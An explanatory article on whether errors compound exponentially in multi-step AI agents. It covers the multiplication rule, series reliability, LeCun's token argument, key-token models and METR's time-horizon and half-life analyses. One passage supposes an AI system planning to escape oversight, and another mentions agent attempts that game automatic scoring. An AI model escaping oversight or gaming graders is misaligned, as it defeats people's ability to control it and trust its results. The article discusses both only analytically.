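# Do errors compound exponentially in multi-step AI agents?

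## The multiplication rule and its assumptions

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a web search or a file edit, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action, until it finishes or gives up. Long tasks can take hundreds of actions, and people who build agents worry that small errors add up. The usual way to estimate the effect is to multiply the success rates of the steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and must get every step right to finish the task. Its chance of finishing a 10-step task is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance falls to about 36% for 20 steps and 0.6% for 100.

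Practitioners like this example. Chip Huyen, who wrote the book *AI Engineering*, gave the figures for 10 and 100 steps in a January 2025 post that jsr6720 quotes in *How AI Agents might practically work*. tianpan.co's *The Compound Accuracy Problem* (2026) uses the same 95% figure to explain how an agent with no bugs in any component can still fail its users almost half the time. The dispute is over whether real agents meet the conditions under which the arithmetic applies, not over the arithmetic itself.

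### From one step to a whole task

A step is one unit of a task that can go right or wrong. It might be a token (a word or piece of a word that a language model generates at one time), a tool call, a decision, or a minute of the time a person would need for the same job. A per-step success rate such as 95% is meaningless unless the step is defined. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, measures a task's length by the number of decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment between start and finish. It also distinguishes the agent, meaning the model and how it is prompted, from the "harness", the surrounding software that runs the loop, calls the tools and retries after failures. Success rates on whole tasks reflect both, so "agent" here covers the two together.

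Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent booking a flight in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The agent has to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews of each candidate flight, apply any discounts, and then choose. Each check is a step in which the agent retrieves a piece of information and combines it with what it already has. They score a step as correct if that update is correct, regardless of earlier mistakes, and a task as correct only if it contains no mistakes. The multiplication rule converts step accuracy into task accuracy.

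An agent with a per-step success rate of *p* has a per-step error rate of *e* = 1 − *p*. A share *p* of its attempts get through the first step, and a share *p* of those also get through the second, which leaves *p* × *p* of the original number. The chance of completing all *n* steps of a task is therefore *p*ⁿ.

This is exponential decay (mathematicians call it geometric when the length comes in whole steps): every added step removes the same share of the surviving attempts. Take 1,000 attempts at 95% per step. Fifty fail on the first step. On the tenth only about 32 fail, because only 630 attempts are left to fail, but 32 out of 630 is still 5%. Engineers call that share the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of length given no failure so far. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, compares it to a speedometer reading: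 it holds for this moment, and the next moment may bring a different one. Under the multiplication rule the needle never moves. (A constant hazard rate is also what gives an agent a half-life, the task length at which its success falls to 50%.)

To find out where an attempt failed, a researcher needs its trace, the record of the agent's actions, tool results and visible reasoning. Many tests report only a pass or a fail. The multiplication rule can still be used to estimate a per-step success rate from the overall one. If an agent completes 60% of 10-step tasks, the rule gives a per-step rate of 0.6^(1/10), or about 95%. This estimate can't be used to test the rule, because it assumes the rule holds.

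### How long a task an agent can manage

The rule can also answer the opposite question, how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops below some target *s*. Set pⁿ equal to *s*, take logarithms of both sides, and

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

With a target of 50%, *n* is just under 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and just under 693 at 0.1%. The length grows about tenfold because ln(1 − *e*) is very nearly −*e* when *e* is small, so the feasible length is close to −ln(*s*) divided by *e*. For any target, halving a small error rate therefore about doubles the feasible length. The table rounds *n* down to whole steps.

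| Per-step success rate | Longest task at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 steps | 2 steps | none |
| 95% | 13 steps | 4 steps | none |
| 99% | 68 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Each column of the table shows how much longer a task an agent can finish as its per-step accuracy improves. Sinha and colleagues point out that a gain from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of short questions but multiplies that length by ten, which is why their title refers to an "illusion". The length also falls sharply across each row as the required reliability rises. An agent with even odds of completing 68 steps can manage only one step if its user wants 99% reliability.

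Jason Gorman, who writes about software development, starts from the same arithmetic but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) argues that going from 90% to 99% reliability is a tenfold improvement, not a 9% one, and takes as much work as getting to 90% did, with the same again for 99.9%. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects the last few percent to be easy, but it doesn't establish that there is a wall. If each extra nine takes the same effort and allows tasks ten times as long, feasible task length grows exponentially with effort. A wall would require each nine to take far more effort than the one before, and whether it does is an engineering question that the formula cannot settle.

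These points matter in the debate over how soon AI could automate long projects or act against human control. A project that takes a team months contains thousands of steps. So, presumably, would an AI system's plan to escape oversight, and a single visible mistake might end that plan. People who accept the rule as it stands can grant that agents are good at short tasks and still forecast that both outcomes are far off. Others can reply, using the inverse of the rule, that a few more cuts in the error rate would be enough to make both possible. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a well-known version of the pessimistic argument in March 2025. Computer Weekly reported him as saying that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest" until it is random whether the answer is right. (By the rule, the chance of a right answer is far worse than random, about 1.5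 in 10²². Even odds over 5,000 steps need an error rate near 1 in 7,200.) Hassabis was talking about planning with world models, which are learned simulations of how the world responds to actions, but Fortune (2025) presented the remark as a description of the problem with AI agents. He evidently does not expect the problem to last, since he predicts in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could arrive within four years. Yet Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, still calls reliable long runs by coding agents highly improbable, and suspects that many people who report them have not noticed that the code is broken.

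### Series systems

The rule comes from reliability engineering and is much older than language models. In that field, a series system works only if every part works. Notes from the University of Texas give the example of a stereo with a CD player of reliability 0.97, an amplifier of 0.99 and two speakers of 0.98 each. The stereo works with probability 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.922, which is lower than the reliability of its worst component.

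The multiplication rule is usually traced to the V-1, the flying bomb that Germany developed during the Second World War. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten missiles all failed, exploding on the launch pad or coming down early in the English Channel, although the builders had taken great care over the quality of the parts. The team called in Robert Lusser to find out why, and he worked out that the reliability of the whole was the product of the reliabilities of the parts, so a machine made of many reliable parts could still be unreliable. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) instead credits Eric Pieruschka, who reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then *n* identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ, which is pⁿ with p = 1/x. The handbook adds that people still sometimes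 call the result Lusser's law.

Engineers use the series model for only some systems. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* restricts it to systems whose parts fail independently and that fail as soon as one part does. It also describes parallel systems, which can survive the loss of a part, and standby systems, which keep a spare switched off until it is needed. NIST reserves the term "hazard rate" for things that fail once, permanently, and considers it a mistake to apply the term to repairable systems.

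A missile in flight cannot replace a faulty valve, but an agent can run a program, read the error message and correct the faulty line. An agent's hazard rate must therefore include only the failures that end its chance of success, not the errors it corrects.

### What has to be true for the rule to hold

Four conditions, taken together, make pⁿ the right answer:

1. The task has a fixed number of steps.
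2. Every step has the same success rate.
3. The outcome of each step is independent of the others.
4. No error can be undone.

Sinha and colleagues assume that every step has the same accuracy, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never corrects itself. They say they make these assumptions only to build intuition. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 argument about tokens. If an assumption fails, the true success rate differs from pⁿ, and whether it is higher or lower depends on which assumption fails and how.

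The rule assumes a fixed number of steps, but an agent can often choose its route. A shortcut raises its chance of success above the rule's figure for the planned length, while detours or needless actions lower it. Variation in length also raises average success slightly, even when the average length stays the same. At 95% per step, the rule gives 60% success for 10 steps. If half of all attempts take 5 steps and half take 15, average success is 62%, because the short attempts gain more than the long ones lose.

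**Equal success rates.** Reliability engineers have to work with averages. If 639 out of 900 valves respond to a command, they use 0.71 for every valve, although the old and badly made ones are surely less reliable. Todinov (2023), in *Can system reliability be predicted from average component reliabilities?*, shows that when independent parts in series have unequal reliabilities, using the average always overstates the system's reliability. This is because the product of unequal success rates is smaller than their average multiplied by itself the same number of times. The same applies to an agent's steps. If nine steps never fail and one fails half the time, the average success rate is 95%, which predicts that the task will succeed 60% of the time, but the actual figure is 50%. The gap is small when the rates are close together. With five steps at 91% and five at 99%, the task succeeds 59.3%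 of the time, and the average predicts 59.9%. The error therefore matters mainly when one or two steps are much harder than the rest.

The per-step success rate *p* can also change as a task gets longer. Applying a *p* measured on short tasks to long ones will overestimate success if later steps fail more often than early ones, and underestimate it if they fail less often.

The multiplication rule assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in the same attempts, the chance of a perfect run is higher than the rule predicts. With an average error rate of 5% per step over 10 steps, the rule predicts that 60% of attempts will contain no errors. If the same 5% of attempts fail at every step, that figure rises to 95%. It falls to 50% if no attempt contains more than one error. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page of guidance for reliability engineers, makes the same point with two equally strong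 parts that suffer the same knock in transit. Whatever breaks one will probably break the other, so a system that needs both does better than the product of their reliabilities. Similarly, a misleading instruction might spoil every step of one of an agent's tasks and leave its other tasks unaffected.

But errors can also cluster because one mistake causes the next, and then it matters how *p* was measured. If it was measured on steps with no mistakes before them, the strict rule does not change, because the first error already fails the task and later ones make no difference. An early mistake that makes later ones more likely lowers the success rate only when the agent could otherwise have recovered.

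The multiplication rule assumes that errors are never undone. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors without taking extra steps or breaking anything else, its effective error rate per step falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *r*). With a 95% success rate per step over 100 steps, an agent that repairs nine errors in ten finishes 61% of its tasks, compared with 0.6% without repair. Real repairs take extra steps, and an agent that "corrects" work that was already right can do worse than one that leaves it alone.

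The formula pⁿ allows for no recovery, so a pipeline that can recover from errors would succeed more often than pⁿ predicts. The tianpan.co article gets this wrong. It calls pⁿ the optimistic case because it says the formula assumes errors are independent, recoverable and visible. Visibility does matter, because an agent can repair an error only if it or some check has noticed it. An error becomes unrecoverable either because the damage cannot be reversed, as with a sent payment or a deleted file that had no backup, or because nobody ever notices it.

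## What counts as a step

The best-known use of the multiplication rule in AI treats each token as a step. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the argument in 2023 about language models in general. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and base each one on the prompt and the tokens already written. A bad token therefore stays in the text and can influence everything after it.

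### LeCun's argument about tokens

LeCun pictures all the texts a model could write as a tree that branches at every token. The correct answers to a question form a smaller tree inside it. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the model out of this smaller tree. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. LeCun grants that training can reduce *e* but argues that it cannot remove it, so the chance of a correct answer must approach zero as answers get longer. At an error rate of 1% per token, answers would have a half-life of about 69 tokens, or some 50 English words. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He wants a redesigned system that searches for a good answer before putting it into words.

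LeCun is more guarded elsewhere. In a March 2024 interview, he called the independence of token errors "a very strong assumption", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Fridman asked whether training on mostly true text might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun replied that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that far more prompts are possible outside its training, and some of them will produce nonsense. This is a good reason to expect a higher error rate on unfamiliar prompts, but not to expect the same error rate at the ten-thousandth token as at the tenth, which the exponential formula assumes. By September 2025, the formula on his slides included the words "assuming independence of errors", as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports.

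The formula no longer appears in the text of *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for an April lecture at Brown University. There, LeCun objects that agents built on language models have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) quotes him as saying that this is a very bad way to choose an action and might be dangerous. His new company, AMI Labs, is building agents around world models instead. But a world model that plans many moves ahead also feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors could compound too. LeCun's answer is to plan at several levels. For a trip from New York to Paris, the upper level works with a few large stages, such as reaching the airport, and lower levels fill in the details. A plan with five stages gives errors fewer chances to build up than a plan with thousands of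 small movements, so a lot depends on the size of a step in LeCun's own research programme too.

### Which texts are correct

Most questions can be answered in many wordings, so an odd choice of word usually does no harm, whereas almost any token could ruin an answer if only one exact wording counted as correct. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter nevertheless found a way to defend the idea of exponential decay. Suppose a model's next-token probabilities differ slightly from those of human writers. As the model writes more, the probability that a human would write its text shrinks exponentially relative to the probability of a typical human text of the same length.

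Another commenter accepted the mathematics but replied that a model's text only needs to make sense, not match human text that closely. Suppose a model always writes "start" where nine human writers in ten would write "begin". After 100 such choices, its text is more than 10⁹⁵ times less probable, as human writing, than the same text with "begin" throughout, yet the meaning is the same. The first commenter then narrowed the concern to models struggling once their own mistakes carry them into text unlike anything in their training. On this view, the risk depends on the material. Models should stay grammatical at any length, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text, but they should find scientific papers harder, because scientists rarely publish their wrong turns.

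The bluntest reply in the thread was that "inner monologue works", which Arbuzov and colleagues, whose own model is described below, credit to the pseudonymous writer Gwern. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can put down a wrong result and then correct it, so the chance of error rises and then falls. The reasoning makes the output longer and the final answer more likely to be right, whereas with a fixed risk of error per token, a longer output would make the answer less likely to be right.

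In LeCun's tree of correct answers, a token leaves the tree only if no continuation could still be correct. When a grader checks only the final result, a wrong line in the reasoning does not leave the tree, because the model can still correct it. Almost all exits then happen at the few tokens that state the result. Multiplying the chances of staying in the tree at each token still gives the chance of a correct answer, provided each chance is calculated only for answers that have stayed in the tree so far. But the assumption that this chance is the same at every token is wrong.

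A stricter grader would give a different tree. A proof checker such as Lean, which checks mathematical proofs line by line, rejects a proof with even one invalid line. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes an experiment on models that work with such a checker and can back up and try again. It would compare LeCun's formula with a process that moves between two states, on track and off track. If the model goes off track with probability *e* at each step and gets back on with probability *r*, its chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*) instead of falling to zero. With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that is 91%. Miranda reports no results yet, and leaves open whether to count tokens, words or proof steps. The choice matters a good deal, because seventy proof steps can make a substantial theorem while seventy tokens make only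 a short paragraph.

### Two error rates instead of one

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, drop the assumption that every token carries the same risk. They divide an output of *n* tokens into *k* key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and *n* − *k* others, which grammar and the surrounding text largely settle. A factual claim or a "not" would contain key tokens. The second half of a stock phrase would not. With a separate error rate for each kind,

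P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k).

If each token in a 5,000-token output has a 1% risk of error, there is almost no chance of success, as in Hassabis's example with the same numbers. If only 50 consequential tokens carry that risk and the rest are safe, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

This changes the starting point but not necessarily the shape of the curve, which depends on how fast *k* grows as outputs get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues consider three cases. If *k* grows in proportion to log *n*, each doubling of the length multiplies success by the same factor, so success falls as a power of *n*. If *k* grows in proportion to the square root of *n*, quadrupling the length doubles *k* and squares the chance of success, a pattern called a stretched exponential. If *k* levels off, success stops falling. The table uses the example above, assumes that non-key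 tokens never cause a failure, and adds the case in which *k* grows in proportion to *n*. The number of key tokens is in brackets.

| Growth of *k* | 5,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | 60.5% (50) | 13.4% (200) | 1.5 in 10²² (5,000) |
| As the square root of *n* | 60.5% (50) | 36.6% (100) | 0.7% (500) |
| As log *n* | 60.5% (50) | 55.8% (58) | 46.1% (77) |
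| Levels off at 50 | 60.5% (50) | 60.5% (50) | 60.5% (50) |

The top row is ordinary exponential decay. Arbuzov and colleagues think the other rows are more accurate because even a book-length argument stays within a limited frame of knowledge and depends on a limited number of critical decisions. Their own evidence conflicts with this view. They cite Fang and colleagues' measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context, and they describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable". But if the share is stable, *k* grows in proportion to *n*, as in the top row. A 9% share would also mean 450 key tokens in 5,000, and a 1% error rate on each would leave a success rate of about 1%.

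The 9% may not be the right number, since a token can matter a great deal without depending on distant text. A digit in a sum, for example, may depend only on the line above it. The share of consequential tokens also varies with the kind of text. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter had GPT-4, a model from 2023, play chess against the program Stockfish and write a paragraph of analysis before each move. It played sensible, legal chess until White's 25th move, a rook capture that gave check, then proposed three replies, all illegal. A few clumsy words in the analysis would have made no difference, but nearly every character matters in chess notation, where a move is only two or three characters long.

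Another commenter observed that long documents tend to be modular, with each section depending less on the ones before it. This is true of a lot of writing, and it should keep a mistake in chapter two from causing mistakes in chapter nine. But modularity doesn't make *k* level off, because a manual with ten times as many chapters has roughly ten times as many facts to get right.

Arbuzov and colleagues also point to a method that compresses what a model has read by 99% and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy, which they say is possible only if *k* is in effect bounded. The result shows that a model can work from a small summary of what it has read, but not how many decisions it has to get right in what it writes. Miranda keeps prompt length and output length separate because only output length appears in LeCun's exponent.

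An error rate of 1 in 100,000 on the other tokens reduces the chance of success by only about 5% for an output of 5,000 tokens, but by more than 99% for one of 500,000, however few key tokens there are. The levelling-off case therefore requires this rate to keep falling as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues expect it to, because more context makes ordinary words easier to predict.

They acknowledge that much of this is conjecture, calling the framework a synthesis, not a derivation, and saying that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on a single benchmark. The three cases therefore rest on supporting evidence, not fitted curves. Their argument that a uniform error rate is incompatible with models writing many coherent pages is also inconclusive, because a uniform rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave 95% of 5,000-token outputs free of errors. Long coherent outputs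 rule out a rate of 1%, but ruling out a constant rate requires measuring success at several lengths and looking at the shape of the curve.

### From tokens to decisions

Some published curves of this kind fall steeply. In a follow-up paper, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues re-examine five papers often cited as evidence of exponential compounding. They conclude that in every case success falls with something other than the number of tokens.

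The first is *Faith and Fate* (2023) by Dziri and colleagues, which LeCun also cites in his Harvard slides to support his formula. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the computation, since the longer numbers add only a few tokens but require many more intermediate results. But a constant error rate per intermediate result does not explain a drop this large. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes 9 single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If a constant error rate per product explained the 59%, GPT-4 would get about 39% of the four-digit problems right. For success to fall to 4% at that rate, the four-digit problems would need six times as many steps as the three-digit ones, and carrying digits does not add nearly that many.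 Single-digit products are a more sensible unit than tokens, but multiplying per-step success rates still overestimates GPT-4's accuracy here.

The second paper, by Kuratov and colleagues (2024), comes closest to separating the two explanations, because its test varies both the length of a text and the number of facts a model must find and combine. As Arbuzov and colleagues read the results, most models did well on single-fact questions in texts of up to 4,000 tokens, but scores fell sharply as the number of facts rose from one to three. Systems that first looked up the relevant passages scored about 60% on single-fact questions regardless of the text's length.

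Karpinska and colleagues (2024) asked models to tell true claims from false ones about novels that averaged 127,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 59.8% when a single sentence was enough to judge the claim and 41.6% when the answer depended on the whole book. That fits the pattern, but the paper doesn't plot accuracy against length, so it can't show that length doesn't lower accuracy. Of the other two papers, one plots success against how long a task takes a person, and the other is a theoretical argument that accuracy collapses once a task requires more information than a model can put into its output.

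The re-audit makes a decent case against using the token as the unit. Its case against the exponential itself is much weaker, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their finding "a relocation, not a dissolution". Suppose an agent makes one hard decision every 100 tokens and gets 99% of them right. Its chance of success falls exponentially, with a half-life of about 69 decisions, or about 6,900 tokens. Assuming a 1% error rate on every token would make the half-life a hundred times too short, but the shape of the curve would still be right. The shape changes only if long tasks contain fewer hard decisions per token than short ones. Arbuzov and colleagues list long agent tasks among the cases where the number of hard decisions may grow with length, and say that nobody has tested their framework on agents.

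They sometimes claim more than this. They report that DeepSeek-R1 still solved more than 10% of problems that took 130 reasoning operations, and say any reasonable constant error rate would predict a figure near zero. But an error rate of 1% per operation predicts 27%, and a rate of 1.8% predicts about 10%.

Applying the argument only to hard decisions also makes it more difficult to test. The 2026 paper defines a hard decision partly by its high error rate and doesn't estimate how common such decisions are. If researchers identify the hard decisions by looking at where a model failed, they can always find a number of decisions that makes the formula fit. To test the formula properly, they have to count the decisions in each task before any model attempts it. That is feasible for multiplication, where the number of digits determines the count, and for questions that combine a known number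 of facts, but it is much less clear how to do it for a week of software engineering.

### Tokens, tool calls and human minutes

Researchers who study agents therefore fall back on units they can count, mainly tokens, tool calls and minutes of human work. These units can give very different measures of the same task. An agent can delete a folder with one tool call and perhaps 20 tokens, and a person can do it in a few seconds. Writing a careful two-page memo might take an agent 1,500 tokens and no tool calls, but take a person all morning. An agent that looks up the same figure on 50 websites makes at least 50 tool calls, but may only have to decide once which figure to collect.

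An agent's tools also change the number of steps. In one experiment that Arbuzov and colleagues describe, a language model wrote short Python programs to do its arithmetic instead of working through it in text. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems with large numbers rose from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came from misreading the problems. A single call to a program that does not make arithmetic mistakes replaced a long series of calculations, each of which could go wrong, but the time a person would need to do the problems by hand stayed the same.

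These differences would matter little if the units always kept the same ratio, because a curve that was exponential in one unit would then be exponential in the others. But suppose the number of decisions grows with the square root of human time, so that a one-hour task contains 50 decisions, a four-hour task 100 and a sixteen-hour task 200. An agent that gets every decision right 99% of the time will finish 60.5% of the one-hour tasks, 36.6% of the four-hour tasks and 13.4% of the sixteen-hour tasks. Its hazard rate per decision is constant, but its hazard rate per hour averages about 40% for the first hour, 15% between the first and fourth hours, and 8% after that. A researcher who measured only hours might conclude that the agent gets more reliable as a task goes on. If longer tasks instead had more decisions per hour, the same agent would seem to get less reliable.

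A curve can also change shape when tasks of equal length contain different numbers of decisions. Suppose half of a set of 5,000-token tasks have 10 decisions each and the other half have 500. At 99% accuracy per decision, the agent finishes 90% of the first half and fewer than 1% of the second, for an average of about 46%. If success decayed exponentially with tokens, doubling both the tokens and the decisions in every task would square that average, bringing it down to 21%. The average instead falls only to 41%, because the agent still finishes most of the tasks with few decisions and was already failing almost all of the others.

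Another drawback of tokens and tool calls is that both depend on how the attempt goes. A struggling agent rereads files, repeats searches and tries again, so its failed attempts may be long because they were failing. Success would then fall as token use rises, even if length did not cause failure. Human working time, the unit that the research organisation METR uses, avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the agent does. But people spend some of their minutes typing and others making choices on which the whole project depends. The hazard rate per human minute therefore combines how often the agent gets a decision wrong with how many decisions a minute of the work contains, and either can change as tasks get longer.

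## The half-life model of agent success

The best-known attempt to show that agents follow something like the multiplication rule also uses human working time as its unit. METR measures how often agents succeed at tasks that take people from a few seconds to several days. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work could explain METR's results. If that is right, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and this one number gives its chance of success at any other length.

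### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has an even chance of success. To measure how long each task takes a person, METR hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

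*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that about four people attempt a typical task. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. The people METR hires start without background knowledge, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

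The agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens, and a program scores each attempt as pass or fail. Human reviewers check attempts that may have gamed the scoring. The time the agent takes does not count toward the result, and when agents succeed they are typically several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can keep working.

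METR next fits a logistic curve to the passes and fails. Nguyen and Fithian write it as

ln(S / (1 − S)) = α − β log₂(t)

where *S* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. S/(1 − S) is the odds of success, so 80% success means odds of 4 to 1. The number α reflects how good the agent is overall, and β how fast its odds shrink as tasks get longer. With β at about 0.69, every doubling of the task length halves the odds. An agent with even odds on one-hour tasks then has odds of 2 to 1 (67% success) on half-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on quarter-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. A larger β would bring the two horizons closer together.

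### From one hour to a working week

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). The paper tested agents on 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon of the best ones had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a suite of 228 tasks. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 days on the old one. The measured horizon of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5, rose from 138 minutes to 214. Long tasks were still scarce. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

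Agents soon reached the top of this suite too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take this estimate literally. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses a new task suite. The suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The best agents can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as one of them and gives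 a doubling time of about 3.6 months, citing The Information. In January, Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that the longest horizon would pass about 40 hours by the end of the year.

The one-week figure applies to work whose result a program can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all kinds of paid work.

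Errors in the human completion times also matter. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

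This kind of error is not necessarily a problem for the half-life model. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the half-life changes by that factor and the shape of the curve stays the same. It is a problem if the proportional error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR used more skilled people on its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but did not have the data to check.

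### A constant chance of failure per minute

Ord began by asking why an agent would have a time horizon of 8 hours when a 16-hour task looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row. Ord's answer is that an agent with a 50% chance of finishing each 8-hour task has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

To turn this into a formula, let λ be the hazard rate per minute of human work. Of the attempts that have not failed by minute *t*, a share λΔt fails during the next short stretch Δt, so

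S(t + Δt) = S(t) × (1 − λΔt).

As the stretches get shorter, this becomes the standard formula for exponential decay, S(t) = e^(−λt). Call the 50% horizon T50. Success is one half at that length, so λ must equal ln(2)/T50, and

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

In this model, T50 is a half-life like that of a radioactive element, but measured in human working time instead of clock time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in the figures Ord used, the hazard rate would be about 1.2% per human minute. The model also implies that an agent that has completed the first three hours of a task is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started, which Ord thought would be a surprising property for a system that reasons.

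Taking logarithms, as with the formula for counted steps, shows that the horizon at success rate *p* is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at success rate *q*. The 80% horizon is therefore ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The table applies this formula to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to an agent with a horizon of one 40-hour week.

| Required success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 59 minutes | If the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
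|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 19 minutes | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

Nobody has measured the values in the last two rows. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a bug, a perfect agent would score 98% and would seem to have no 99% horizon.

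Ord's version of the multiplication rule uses the time a task would take a human, so nobody has to count steps. An hour of work could be one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks, and the model gives the same chance of completing all of it. This avoids having to decide in advance which decisions are hard. But it assumes that a minute of human work carries the same risk in a short task as in a long one.

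METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems. The half-life model can apply to such a task, since it only assumes that the chance of getting through the next hour, given success so far, stays the same. But there is no obvious reason why the fifth hour of debugging should be exactly as risky as the first.

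### How well the curve fits

Ord tested the predicted ratio on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, or 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or 0.25 of the 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were.

Ord also fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents. They fitted better than METR's logistic curves for some agents, worse for others, and about equally well overall. Ord preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable number where METR's curve has two, and because a constant hazard rate is the simplest assumption about failure. Any other curve implies that the hazard rate changes systematically with task length, which Ord thought the data did not justify. Simplicity is a sensible reason to start with the exponential but a weaker reason to believe it, because the two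 curves are nearly the same over most of the range in which METR had plenty of tasks. The next table compares them for an agent whose 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon, about the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task length | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 80% |
| Half | 71% | 67% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 33% |
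| Four times | 6% | 20% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 11% |

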